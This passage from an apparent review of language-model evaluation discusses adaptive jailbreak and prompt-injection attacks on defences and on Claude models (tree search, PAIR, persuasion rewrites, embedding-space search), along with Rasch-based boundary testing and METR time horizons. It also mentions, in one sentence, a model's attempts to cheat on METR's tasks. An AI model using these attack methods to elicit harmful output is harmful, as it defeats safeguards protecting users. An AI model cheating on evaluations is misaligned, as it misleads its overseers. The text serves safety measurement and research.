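GPT-5 Mini is a partial exception. The static attack never worked on it, even without a defence, so a fixed test could not have separated any of the five rows. The search did separate them. Spotlighting reduced the search's success rate from 75 to 47 percent, a larger drop than sampling error would explain with 80 scenarios. This doesn't fit the claim by Nasr and colleagues that the prompting defences give no more protection than the undefended model has, although they also warn that the search varies a lot from run to run. They expect a bigger budget would break GPT-5 Mini as well, but didn't test this.

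As a group, the human competitors did better than the search, succeeding on all 29 scenarios that both attempted, compared with 69 percent for the search. This comparison favours the people because it sets many of them against a single run of the program. Of the three competitors who tried all 29 scenarios, one did better than the search, with 75 percent, and the other two did worse. The competitors didn't know which defence they faced, or whether there was one.

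### Three Claude models under attack

Most of those defences were research prototypes or add-ons. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three current commercial models from Anthropic: Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Franco heads the AI Security Lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence in Turin, and the study is independent of Anthropic.

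The requests numbered 7,826, in ten categories of harm. Franco used four kinds of attack:

- Tree search, known as TAP, is a branching version of PAIR. An attacker model writes several candidate prompts, drops the weak ones and develops the others for up to three steps.
- PAIR ran for up to 12 rounds in 8 parallel streams.
- Persuasion, known as PAP, rewrites a request once, for example with an appeal to authority, and uses no feedback from the target.
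- Six static disguises include encodings, split-up text and role-play templates.

Five judge models from five companies checked every apparent success, and Franco counted it only if at least four agreed that the answer was harmful.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAIR (incomplete runs) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
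| Static disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| Tree search and persuasion pooled | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

The pooled row gives Franco's headline rates because it combines the only two attacks that all three models faced in full. Half of these attempts are one-shot persuasion, so the rates don't measure adaptive attacks alone.

Franco divides successes by attempts, which makes tree search look 50 times as effective as the static disguises on Opus 4.8 and well over 100 times as effective on Fable 5. An attempt at tree search can include many prompts, whereas a static attempt is one disguise applied to one request, so the share of requests each method broke is a fairer comparison. The static disguises succeeded 80 times on Opus 4.8, so they broke at most 80 of the 7,826 requests, or 1.0 percent, compared with 8.5 percent for tree search. On Fable 5, they broke at most 0.2 percent, compared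 with 5.0 percent for tree search. The share for tree search is still at least 8 times as large on Opus 4.8 and at least 23 times as large on Fable 5, and a tester who used only these static disguises would have thought both models nearly unbreakable.

It is less clear how much of this advantage comes from reacting to refusals. About half of tree search's successes against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came at its first step, when the attacker model normally has no reply to learn from. On Fable 5.1, a single persuasive rewrite did almost as well as the full search. Much of the advantage may come from having a capable model write a new prompt for each request, with or without feedback.

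Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, had the highest pooled rate, but Franco is cautious about the size of its lead. The attacks on it came some months later, from a newer attacker model, so either a weaker target or a stronger attacker could have raised the rate. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have improved both attacks about equally, whereas persuasion improved far more than tree search between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because the newer attacker may just be better at writing persuasive prose. Nobody has run the newer attacker against Fable 5, which would settle the question. Fable 5 has the lowest rate no matter how many judges must agree, but the order of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 depends on that number.

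Tree search succeeded 393 times against Fable 5, while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on that model in 1,500 tries. The two studies defined success differently. FAR.AI looked for one reusable attack that works on most requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, while Franco counted a request as broken if a prompt written for it worked. Where the subjects overlap, the results agree fairly well. Tree search broke only 4 of Franco's cybersecurity requests on Fable 5, or 0.6 percent. The model was much weaker on misinformation, which FAR.AI didn't test.

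### Does a strong enough attacker make every system look alike?

Nasr and colleagues warn readers not to compare their success rates across defences. They attacked Circuit Breakers with reinforcement learning on a set of harmful requests, and PIGuard with search and human competitors on AgentDojo, so rates of 100 percent for the first and 71 percent for the second don't show which defence is stronger. They also say they didn't study how hard each defence is to break, so their results mainly show that somebody who tries hard enough can get through.

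Competitors eventually got past both the MELON and PromptGuard filters, but a buyer would also want to know how often attacks succeeded against each. In the competition, 11.1 percent of submissions succeeded against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defence, and 0.4 percent succeeded with MELON. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3 percent succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8 percent with it. These rates are rough because they combine submissions from experts and beginners, but it would still be odd to treat the two defences as equivalent. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against casual attackers.

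Critics also object that every defence fails against an attacker with no limits, so the test can't help anyone choose between them. But the attackers that Nasr and colleagues used had limits. The search stopped after 800 queries, and when it succeeded, its first success typically took between 13 and 110, depending on the model and the defence. Reinforcement learning is more demanding because it retrains the attacker model. Still, the objection doesn't apply to a defence that fails after a few dozen queries.

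Contrary to the objection, some defences hold up at least partly against adaptive attacks. In 2018, adversarial training kept some of its protection against attacks that broke most competing defences. The twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues tested don't show that nothing works against prompt injection, because the study left out a class of defence against which its attack was bound to fail in most scenarios. In these systems, such as CaMeL, the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text, so injected instructions can't change the plan. But such an agent can't do tasks in which the next action depends on what it reads.

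Franco's figures partly support the critics. The three models differed greatly in how often they replied to the attacking prompts. Opus 4.8 answered 91 percent of them, Fable 5 only 56 percent and Fable 5.1 76 percent. Among the attempts that got an answer, persuasion succeeded 3.1 percent of the time on Opus 4.8, 0.7 percent on Fable 5 and 9.5 percent on Fable 5.1. Tree search, the stronger attack, narrowed those differences, with success rates of 10.1, 9.7 and 12.1 percent respectively. However, an empty reply to a harmful request is a successful defence, and anyone worried about misuse should credit Fable 5 for it. The figures for answered prompts are therefore more useful for explaining why Fable 5 did better than for deciding whether it did.

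Limiting the number of attempts can preserve the differences between models while still letting the attacker adapt. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li gave an attacker model 15 rounds against agents in 21 scenarios. The attacker remembered earlier replies, but the target started each round with no memory of the previous ones. The attacker succeeded in the first round in 0 to 1 percent of cases, and within 15 rounds in 8.3 to 19.0 percent. In 15 of the scenarios, the results distinguished between at least two models. The attacker's overall success rates against Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were similar, but in one scenario it succeeded 60 percent of the time against Opus and 7 percent against GPT-5.4.

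Some of the increase over 15 rounds may come from repeated attempts rather than adaptation. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in about 14 percent of cases (1 − 0.99¹⁵), even if the attacker learned nothing. To separate learning from repetition, a tester could give a second attacker 15 attempts but hide the target's replies from it.

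## The case for locating the point where a model starts to fail

A test that a system nearly always passes or nearly always fails gives little information about how that system compares with others. The static attack that never worked on GPT-5 Mini is one example.

Wang and colleagues see the same ceiling and floor effects in capability tests. They cite scores of 91.3 percent for Claude Opus and 90.4 percent for Qwen Plus on GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, but the same two models are over 20 percent apart on the harder SuperGPQA. Benchmark builders usually respond to saturation by writing a harder set, which works until models saturate that one too. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues proposed boundary search as an alternative and called it Dynamic Boundary Evaluation. They call the prompts a model passes about half the time its boundary items.

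### The Rasch model

The scale comes from a formula that the Danish statistician Georg Rasch published in 1960 for intelligence and school tests. It gives each language model one number for ability, θ, and each prompt one number for difficulty, β. The chance p of a pass depends only on the difference between them:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)), or equivalently ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − β

The left side of the second form is the natural logarithm of the odds of passing, measured in logits. Each extra logit of ability multiplies the odds of passing by about 2.7. A model passes half the time when its ability equals the prompt's difficulty, 73 percent of the time when its ability is one logit higher, 88 percent at two logits higher and 95 percent at three.

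If the formula holds, the difference between a model's log-odds on two prompts is the difference in the prompts' difficulties, because the model's ability cancels out. Difficulty cancels out in the same way when a tester compares two models. Psychometricians call this property specific objectivity. It would let a tester compare two models that have never answered the same prompt, which isn't possible with the fixed sets described earlier.

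The case for boundary items follows from the formula. Let y be 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The log-likelihood of one trial is

y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

When θ rises slightly, p rises at the rate p(1 − p). The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to θ is therefore y(1 − p) − (1 − y)p, which simplifies to y − p. Statisticians define the information in a trial as the variance of this slope. Since y is 1 with probability p, the variance is

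information per trial = p(1 − p)

The information from a single trial, p(1 − p), is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. Information from independent trials adds up, so the standard error of the ability estimate after n trials is about 1/√(n p(1 − p)).

| Pass probability | Information from 400 trials | Standard error of ability (logits) | Trials needed for a standard error of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
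| 0.50 | 100 | 0.10 | 400 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 0.23 | about 2,100 |
| 0.99 | 4 | 0.50 | about 10,100 |

At a success rate of 0.99, the tester expects four failures in 400 trials but could easily see three or six by chance. Those two counts give ability estimates 0.7 logits apart.

Prompts at the boundary, where a model passes about half the time, are the best for placing it on the ability scale, but they give the least precise estimates of the pass rate on a single prompt. With 400 trials, the estimate is accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points when the pass rate is 0.5 and about 0.5 points when it is 0.99. The usefulness of the model's position on the scale depends on whether the formula also describes its behaviour away from the boundary.

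### Building and extending the scale

Wang and colleagues built separate scales for four categories: refusing harmful requests, answering harmless requests that look dangerous, following checkable writing instructions, and resisting a user who insists on a false claim. For each category, they started with plain requests and a list of "skills", operations that make a request harder to handle correctly. The harmful category has 875 requests and 397 skills, all known jailbreak techniques. For writing instructions, a skill is a constraint such as a word limit. Each prompt combines one request with up to three skills. A language model rewrites the request to include the skills, except for writing instructions, where a template is enough. The 397 jailbreak skills alone allow about ten million combinations of three.

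To calibrate the difficulties, Wang and colleagues drew 500 random combinations per category and sent them to a panel of nine open-weight models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and DeepSeek lines. They planned 40 trials for every pair of model and prompt, or 180,000 answers per category. To save money, they stopped after 14 trials if every model had passed all 14 or failed all 14. They kept the prompts that at least one model passed between 20 and 80 percent of the time, which left 183 to 416 per category. They then chose the abilities and difficulties that made the observed counts most likely, with the average ability of the panel set to zero. These prompts, with their difficulties fixed, form the anchor bank.

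A new model first answers five prompts of widely spread difficulty, which give a first estimate of its ability. The program then picks the unused prompt whose difficulty is closest to the current estimate, because that prompt gives the most information. It sends the prompt to the model 40 times and updates the estimate. It repeats these steps until the estimate has moved by less than 0.02 logits three times in a row, or until it has used about 50 prompts. Computerised exams for people work in a similar way, and *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) had already applied the idea to language models.

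If the estimate settles more than half a logit outside the range of the panel, the bank has too few prompts near the new model's boundary. The program then searches for more:

1. It picks a request, a number of skills from zero to three, and the skills themselves, favouring choices that have produced near-boundary prompts before.
2. It composes the prompt, sends it to the new model up to 40 times and calculates the pass rate p̂.
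3. It gives the prompt a reward of 1 − 2|p̂ − 0.5|.
4. It updates its preferences. After a prompt that was too easy it shifts towards more skills, and after one that was too hard towards fewer.

The search's reward is 1 when the model passes a prompt half the time and 0 when it always or never passes. A prompt that always breaks the model therefore scores 0, although an attacker's search would score it highest. This search stops after finding 50 boundary items, after 1,000 rounds, or after 200 rounds without a new boundary item.

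The new prompts don't yet have a place on the scale. With answers from the new model alone, a tester can't distinguish a strong model facing hard prompts from a weak model facing easy ones. The nine panel models therefore also answer the new prompts, which takes another 18,000 answers for 50 prompts. Wang and colleagues hold the panel's abilities fixed, estimate the new prompts' difficulties from the panel's answers, and then re-estimate the new model's ability.

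### How well the scale held up

Wang and colleagues checked how much the scale depends on any one panel model by leaving out each in turn and repeating the calibration. The order of the prompts hardly changed. The lowest rank correlation with the full calibration was between 0.978 and 0.992, depending on the category, and no omitted model's ability moved by more than 0.082 logits. The difficulties of individual prompts were less stable. The typical shift was 2.5 to 3.6 times what chance would produce if the Rasch model were exactly right, and in every category at least one prompt moved by more than 10 logits. A shift of that size can turn a prompt that a model passes 99 percent of the time into one that it fails 99 percent of the time. They acknowledge that this check doesn't show what would happen with an entirely different panel.

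Wang and colleagues next ran the search on each panel model and had the whole panel answer the prompts it found. The search found harder prompts for stronger models, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.97 between a model's ability and the average difficulty of its prompts. When they left out each model's own answers in estimating the difficulty of its prompts, the correlations were 0.82 to 0.97, so the pattern isn't just a result of using the same answers twice.

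They also calculated how often each model should pass the prompts found for it, given its position on the scale. This predicted rate should be 0.5, and it was usually close. The largest error was for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on harmful requests, with a predicted pass rate of 0.83. The search had kept prompts that this model refused about half the time, but based on its position on the scale, it should have refused them five times in six. Mistral Nemo had a smaller error, with a predicted rate of 0.71. In both cases, a search aimed at one model seems to have found weaknesses that most of the panel doesn't share. This matters to anyone worried about attacks, because the model's position on the scale makes it look safer against these prompts than it is.

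The hardest check used five models from families outside the panel: Olmo 3, Granite 4.1, phi-4, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Falcon-H1R. The full bank's ability estimate was within the panel's range in 13 of the 20 combinations of model and category. In those 13, the short adaptive test differed from the full bank by an average of 0.13 to 0.24 logits, depending on the category. This is several times the theoretical standard error of 0.045 for about 2,000 trials near the boundary. Sending one prompt 40 times reduces the noise for that prompt, but the prompt may still be unusually easy or hard for a particular model. More prompts with fewer repeats would probably have worked better for this purpose.

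For six of the seven combinations outside the range, Wang and colleagues added new boundary items:

| Model and category | Short test | Full bank | Short test plus new items | Full bank plus new items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1R, harmful requests | +4.91 | +3.60 | +3.12 | +3.28 |
| phi-4, harmful requests | +2.76 | +2.19 | +2.80 | +2.26 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, harmful requests | +2.11 | +1.78 | +2.01 | +1.79 |
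| Falcon-H1R, harmless requests | −1.81 | −2.20 | −2.34 | −2.22 |
| Falcon-H1R, writing instructions | +1.28 | +1.38 | +1.99 | +1.76 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, false claims | +1.78 | +3.13 | +2.35 | +2.96 |

The first row is the strongest evidence for the method. Falcon-H1R refused harmful requests far more reliably than any panel model. The panel's abilities ranged from −0.76 to +1.05, and the short test estimated Falcon-H1R's at +4.91. With the new items, the estimate fell to +3.12, or +3.28 with the full bank included, so the short test had overstated the odds of refusal by a factor of five or six. The gap between the two estimates shrank from 1.31 logits to 0.16.

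The other rows are less impressive. For phi-4, the gap between the two estimates fell only from 0.57 logits before the extension to 0.54 after it, still more than ten times the reported standard errors. Those standard errors are too small because they leave out uncertainty in the prompts' difficulties. For Falcon-H1R on writing instructions, the gap grew. On false claims, the short test put Phi-4-reasoning-plus at +1.78, well within the panel's range, but the full bank put it at +3.13. An estimate of +1.78 wouldn't trigger the search for new items, so a tester relying on the short test could miss that the model needed them.

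### JailBound and unstable refusals

In *JailBound*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply a related idea to jailbreaks. Their program changes a prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens in the model. It scores each candidate by how much more likely the model is to start by agreeing than by refusing. One search looks for high scores that change little when the embeddings change slightly, and a second looks for high scores that change a lot, to try to find places where the model is about to switch between refusing and complying.

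The second search did find less stable places. Wu and colleagues slightly perturbed the results of both searches and counted how often the judge's verdict changed. At the largest perturbation they report, it changed 39 to 46 percent of the time for the second search, compared with 13 to 16 percent for the first. The first search produced more successful attacks on the model it was run on. But when Wu and colleagues tried prompts optimised on one Qwen model against other models, those from the second search worked better. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, they succeeded 25.5 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for those from the first.

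In JailBound, Wu and colleagues neither search for a pass rate of one half nor place models on a shared scale, and they say their sensitivity measure doesn't estimate the distance to a safety boundary. The searches also require access to a model's weights and a step that turns the optimised embeddings back into text, which lowered the average success rate from 37.1 to 30.3 percent. They tested 46 models, a broader trial than Dynamic Boundary Evaluation has had, but JailBound addresses a narrower question.

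### Judges, skill lists and the panel

Wang and colleagues use a language model as the judge in three of the four categories. If that judge made errors at the rates Timm and colleagues measured for their own graders, a prompt that a model refuses half the time would appear to be refused 61 percent of the time, a shift of 0.43 logits. If the judge makes the same mistakes with every model, most of the error goes into the estimated difficulty of the prompts, and the ranking of the models stays the same. If it misses more of one developer's harmful answers, perhaps because they are worded more cautiously, that developer's models will look safer than they are.

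Judging errors do even more damage far from the boundary. A judge that marks a success as a failure 2.3 percent of the time would record failures for a model that never fails, and no model's ability could appear to exceed a prompt's difficulty by more than about 3.7 logits. This is a practical reason to use prompts near the boundary, where real failures are common enough to outnumber false ones.

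The skill lists limit the search the way a collection of attacks limits a fixed test, and a developer could train against them just as easily. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that larger lists might reveal boundary regions their search can't reach.

The panel is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to test the newest commercial models, because it contains none of them. Suppose the search finds a prompt with a true difficulty of +5 that a frontier model refuses half the time. The panel's best model, at +1.05, would be expected to refuse it 1.9 percent of the time, or less than once in 40 trials, and the other eight even less often. It would be hard to tell from the panel's answers whether the difficulty was +5 or +7. Adding stronger models to the panel would solve this, but their providers charge for every answer and may retire them.

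Nine models are also very few for calibration. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that repeated queries to the same model reduce noise but don't add independent respondents. Even with tens or hundreds of models, estimates of difficulty can be much less precise than those from exams taken by many people.

### Does one scale fit language models?

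The Rasch model assumes that one ability explains how a language model does on every prompt in a category. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, provide the broadest test of this assumption on safety data. They used answers from up to 192 language models to estimate each model's ability on each of eight safety benchmarks. A single factor explained 47 percent of the variance in these abilities and fitted poorly, while three factors explained 77 percent. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues interpret the three factors as strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and the handling of harm that depends on context, and conclude that no single safety ability can summarise the benchmarks.

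Wang and colleagues partly avoid this objection by keeping their four categories separate. In the larger study, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Falcon-H1R showed the same trade-off, scoring far above the panel on harmful requests and far below it on harmless ones. Averaging these results into a single safety scale would have hidden both.

A single category may still contain more than one ability. More than half of the harmful requests that Wang and colleagues use come from two older benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench. In the analysis by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, HarmBench belongs to the strictness factor and AdvBench to the factor for contextual harm. The two factors have a correlation of 0.65, so they overlap only partly. But AdvBench and the other benchmark in its group are the only two of the eight scored by simple text matching,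 so their factor may partly reflect the scoring method. That would make the split less of a problem for Wang and colleagues, who use one judge for all harmful requests.

The Rasch model also assumes that every prompt separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected this assumption on all eight benchmarks. They use a formula that gives each prompt a discrimination a, which sets how quickly the pass probability p changes with ability. The information per trial becomes a²p(1 − p). For any one prompt, this is still highest at a pass rate of one half, but a prompt with high discrimination can be more informative away from the boundary than a prompt with low discrimination at the boundary. With a discrimination of 2 and a pass rate of 0.9, a trial gives 0.36 units of information, compared with 0.25 for a prompt with a discrimination of 1 and a pass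 rate of 0.5, so a search that rewards only closeness to one half would choose the less informative prompt.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten well-chosen prompts were enough to recover a model's full score on several of the benchmarks, at 1 to 3 percent of the usual cost. Their results are evidence against the simplest version of the scale, but they support adaptive testing, which chooses prompts to suit the model.

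Two models can also reach the same position on a scale by succeeding at different things. In *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,348 language models on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. A small Phi model and a large DeepSeek model differed by only 14 correct answers, but on 2,158 questions exactly one of the two was right. Much of the difference came from a tendency to do better when the correct answer took a particular form, such as "Yes" or option B. When Luo and colleagues removed the estimated effect of this tendency from the scores, the Phi model fell from 396th to 814th place and the DeepSeek model rose from 344th to 97th.

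One of their examples shows how a score near 50 percent can mislead. On a logic task with yes-or-no answers, one model got all 122 questions whose answer was "Yes" right and all 128 whose answer was "No" wrong. Another did the reverse. Both scored about half, but neither was near its boundary on any question. Wang and colleagues send each prompt many times, so they can distinguish a prompt that a model passes half the time from a set of prompts of which it passes half. They would still have trouble placing these two models on one scale, because the questions that are easy for one are hard for the other.

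Difficulty can also change with the language of the test. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages? (2026)* compares Rasch model estimates of the difficulty of the same questions in different languages. The average rank correlation between languages was about 0.50 for a set of mathematics problems and 0.52 for a broad exam. A tester would probably need to calibrate each language separately.

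Building many prompts from the same skills causes a related problem. The Rasch model treats answers to different prompts as independent once ability is known. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism (2026)* warns that this assumption often fails when items share context or reward the same trick. If twenty prompts in the bank use one role-play frame and a model is weak against it, the tester counts a single weakness twenty times.

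Defenders of the Rasch model have three replies. The first is that data should have to meet the requirements of the measuring scale. *Rating the Raters (2026)* explains that in the Rasch tradition, data must fit the model because comparisons would otherwise depend on the particular test. A formula with extra parameters for each prompt may describe the answers better but lose this independence from the test.

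A prompt that doesn't fit the scale may therefore be a bad prompt. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks (2025)* uses misfit to find questions that are probably invalid, such as those with a wrong answer key. This works well for exams but is dangerous in safety testing. In the invented example from the first section, the version in a language for which model B had little safety training would fit the scale badly, and a tester who deleted it for that reason would lose the most important finding about B.

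The third reply concerns prediction. Wang and colleagues hid a random tenth of their results and tested how well several formulas predicted them. The Rasch model predicted best in three of the four categories, even though richer formulas fitted the visible results better. On harmful requests, a formula that also allows for sharpness and lucky passes did better. Wang and colleagues point out that their nine models provide little data for fitting a richer formula. When Luo and colleagues ran a similar test with 100 models, allowing for interactions between models and questions improved the predictions in all ten trials. The Rasch model is probably a sensible choice for nine models, but the larger studies suggest that it is too simple for language models in general.

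### Attackers and rare failures

Even with a perfect scale, the halfway point may not be what a tester should care about, because an attacker needs only one success. Suppose a model is three logits above the difficulty of a forbidden request, so that it fails to refuse 4.7 percent of the time. By the information formula, this is a poor prompt for measuring the model, but an attacker who makes 100 independent tries with it will get at least one harmful answer about 99 percent of the time. To bring that chance down to 1 percent, the model would have to be about 9.2 logits above the prompt.

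The halfway point is also only an indirect guide for users who need reliability, such as the firm that processes invoices.

Wang and colleagues could answer that the halfway point is used to estimate ability, and that the Rasch formula then gives the failure rate at any other difficulty. The tester would measure where estimating ability takes the fewest trials and calculate the rest. This depends on the formula holding far from the boundary, and items at the boundary provide almost no evidence about whether it does. Suppose that a model follows the formula except that, on 1 percent of tries, it complies for some unrelated reason. On a prompt six logits below its ability, the formula alone gives a failure rate of 0.25 percent and a 22 percent chance of at least one failure in 100 tries. With the extra failures, the rate is 1.2 percent and the chance is 71 percent. At the boundary, the extra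 failures would lower the pass rate only from 50 to 49.5 percent, which 400 trials could not detect.

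## The case for mapping capabilities

The Phi and DeepSeek models that Luo and colleagues compared had nearly equal scores but often got different questions right. People who map capabilities think such cases are normal. In their view, a single point on a difficulty scale can't describe a model's limit, because the same model may fail at a low difficulty on one kind of task and only at a high difficulty on another.

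Suppose a tester sorts programming tasks by length and by how clearly the client has described the result. A model's probability of passing depends on both, so its limit is a line on a grid of length against clarity, where that probability falls to one half. Adding a third feature, such as the programming language, turns the line into a surface. A model might reach its limit at two days of work on clearly described tasks and at twenty minutes on vague ones. Its average score would then depend mostly on how many tasks of each kind the tester happened to include.

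### METR's time horizon

The best-known map has only one axis. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sorts tasks by how long they take a skilled person. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.
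2. It puts the model in a harness and runs it six times on each task.
3. It fits a logistic curve that predicts success from task length, and finds the lengths at which the curve crosses 50 and 80 percent.

If t is the human time and h is the 50% time horizon, the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

The number b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the Rasch curve with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty, except that each model has its own slope. Setting p to 0.8 gives

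80% horizon = h / 4^(1/b)

The two horizons can be far apart. For Claude Opus 4.5 on the original suite, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These figures imply that b is about 0.58, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third. On the same curve, the model would finish a third of 16-hour tasks but reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person about seven seconds. The seven-second figure is an extrapolation. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result. A firm that wants to leave an agent unsupervised should plan around the 80% horizon of 27 minutes, or less.

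The 50% figure also averages over tasks of similar length that differ in difficulty for the model. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Length alone can't explain this split, so a useful map needs at least one more axis.

### How the suite ran out of hard tasks

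In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people 8 hours or more from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the others. Its estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon rose from 289 to 320 minutes, and the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 21 hours to 12.

Other estimates moved much more. GPT-5 went from 138 to 214 minutes, while one early version of GPT-4 dropped from 8.5 to 3.6. METR attributes these changes mainly to the new tasks and to random noise. Among models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time of the horizon fell from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so even a map with one axis depends on which tasks the tester puts along it. (In March, METR also corrected a statistical mistake that had affected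 its measurements.)

By May, the enlarged suite was also too easy. METR put the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long. When a model passes nearly every task, the fitted curve crosses 50 percent beyond the longest tasks, so the estimate depends on a few results and on the assumed shape of the curve. In June, METR (2026) found that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol also depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat.

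METR has since moved towards more varied tests. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget and an exercise in rating conceptual arguments. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a broader update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title includes the claim that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

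Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that requires judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, but its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A single time horizon based on coding would not have revealed either weakness.

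The horizon changes with the test conditions too. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures what models can do without writing out their reasoning first. Under this restriction, models such as GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of roughly three minutes across 43 benchmarks. The tasks differ from METR's, so the lack of written reasoning doesn't fully explain why the horizon is minutes rather than hours. But a time horizon means little unless the tester also states the kind of task and the elicitation method.

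### Choosing items from existing benchmarks

A map with many axes needs enough questions along each one, and having every model answer every question takes a lot of compute. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* uses earlier models' answers to estimate each question's difficulty and discrimination, then chooses questions adaptively for each new model, much as Wang and colleagues do with their anchor bank. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, this gave more valid and more stable results than random sampling while using fifty times fewer questions. The gain in validity came mostly from reporting ability instead of accuracy, and the gain in stability came mostly from choosing the questions adaptively.

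ATLAS, which Li, Tang and colleagues introduced in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), works in much the same way. On HellaSwag, a benchmark of 5,608 questions about everyday situations, it needed only about 40 questions to come close to the ability estimate from the full set. Li and colleagues also found that 3 to 6 percent of the questions in five large benchmarks had negative discrimination, meaning that stronger models did worse on them than weaker ones. Wrong answer keys are a likely cause.

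With reductions this large, a tester could ask 50 questions from each of twelve benchmarks using about a tenth of the computation needed to run HellaSwag in full. But neither method adds an axis. Each gives a model one position per benchmark, based on question difficulties estimated from older models. If different questions are hard for a new model, as Luo and colleagues found for the Phi and DeepSeek models, the short test may give it a precise but incorrect position.

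### Profiles over several abilities

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote rubrics that rate what a question demands on 18 scales, including logical reasoning and several fields of knowledge. A language model applied the rubrics to about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks and gave each question a level from 0 upwards on every scale. Zhou and colleagues then plotted the success of 15 models against the level of demand and recorded the level on each scale at which a model succeeds half the time, which gives each model a profile of 18 boundary points instead of one.

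The ratings describe the questions, so testers can reuse them for every new model. Testers can also use them to predict whether a model will succeed on questions it hasn't answered yet. For models such as GPT-4o, these predictions were right about 88 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the scales capture something real, although it doesn't show that they measure 18 separate abilities. A question that requires difficult reasoning often requires specialised knowledge as well, and a wrong answer doesn't show which one the model lacked.

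Companies that deploy models often want a narrower profile. In *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues at the software company EPAM test models inside small but complete applications, such as an agent that moves databases from Oracle to PostgreSQL. Each application has its own data, evaluator and list of properties to measure. The testing software blocks comparisons between values measured under different conditions.

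One of their results helps explain this caution. The same configuration change improved the recognition of users' intentions by 4.6 percentage points in one deployment, reduced it by 3.4 points in a second and made no difference in a third. A company that relied on a profile from the first deployment would have chosen the wrong configuration for the second. Grynets and colleagues acknowledge that some of their comparisons rest on small samples or single runs. But if even part of this variation is real, a company can't use a map of the model alone to predict how its own application will behave.

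### Automated search for weak spots

In each of these methods, a person or an existing benchmark supplies the categories, but *EvalTree* (2025), by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, builds them from the questions. A language model describes the skill each question requires. Starting from the full set, the program repeatedly splits the questions into groups with similar descriptions, producing a tree of increasingly specific skills. It then looks for branches where the model being tested does significantly worse. This requires no new test questions, because it reorganises results the tester already has. *EvalTree* found weaknesses more precisely than competing methods, and training data aimed at those weaknesses improved a model more than data chosen in other ways.

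Searching many groups for low scores also produces false alarms. Suppose a model has an 80 percent chance of passing each question, and a tester divides 5,000 questions into 200 groups of 25. The chance that a given group has 15 or fewer right answers is about 1.7 percent, so about three or four groups will score 60 percent or less even though the model has no weak spot. The tester can check each suspicious group by writing new questions for it and running the model on them.

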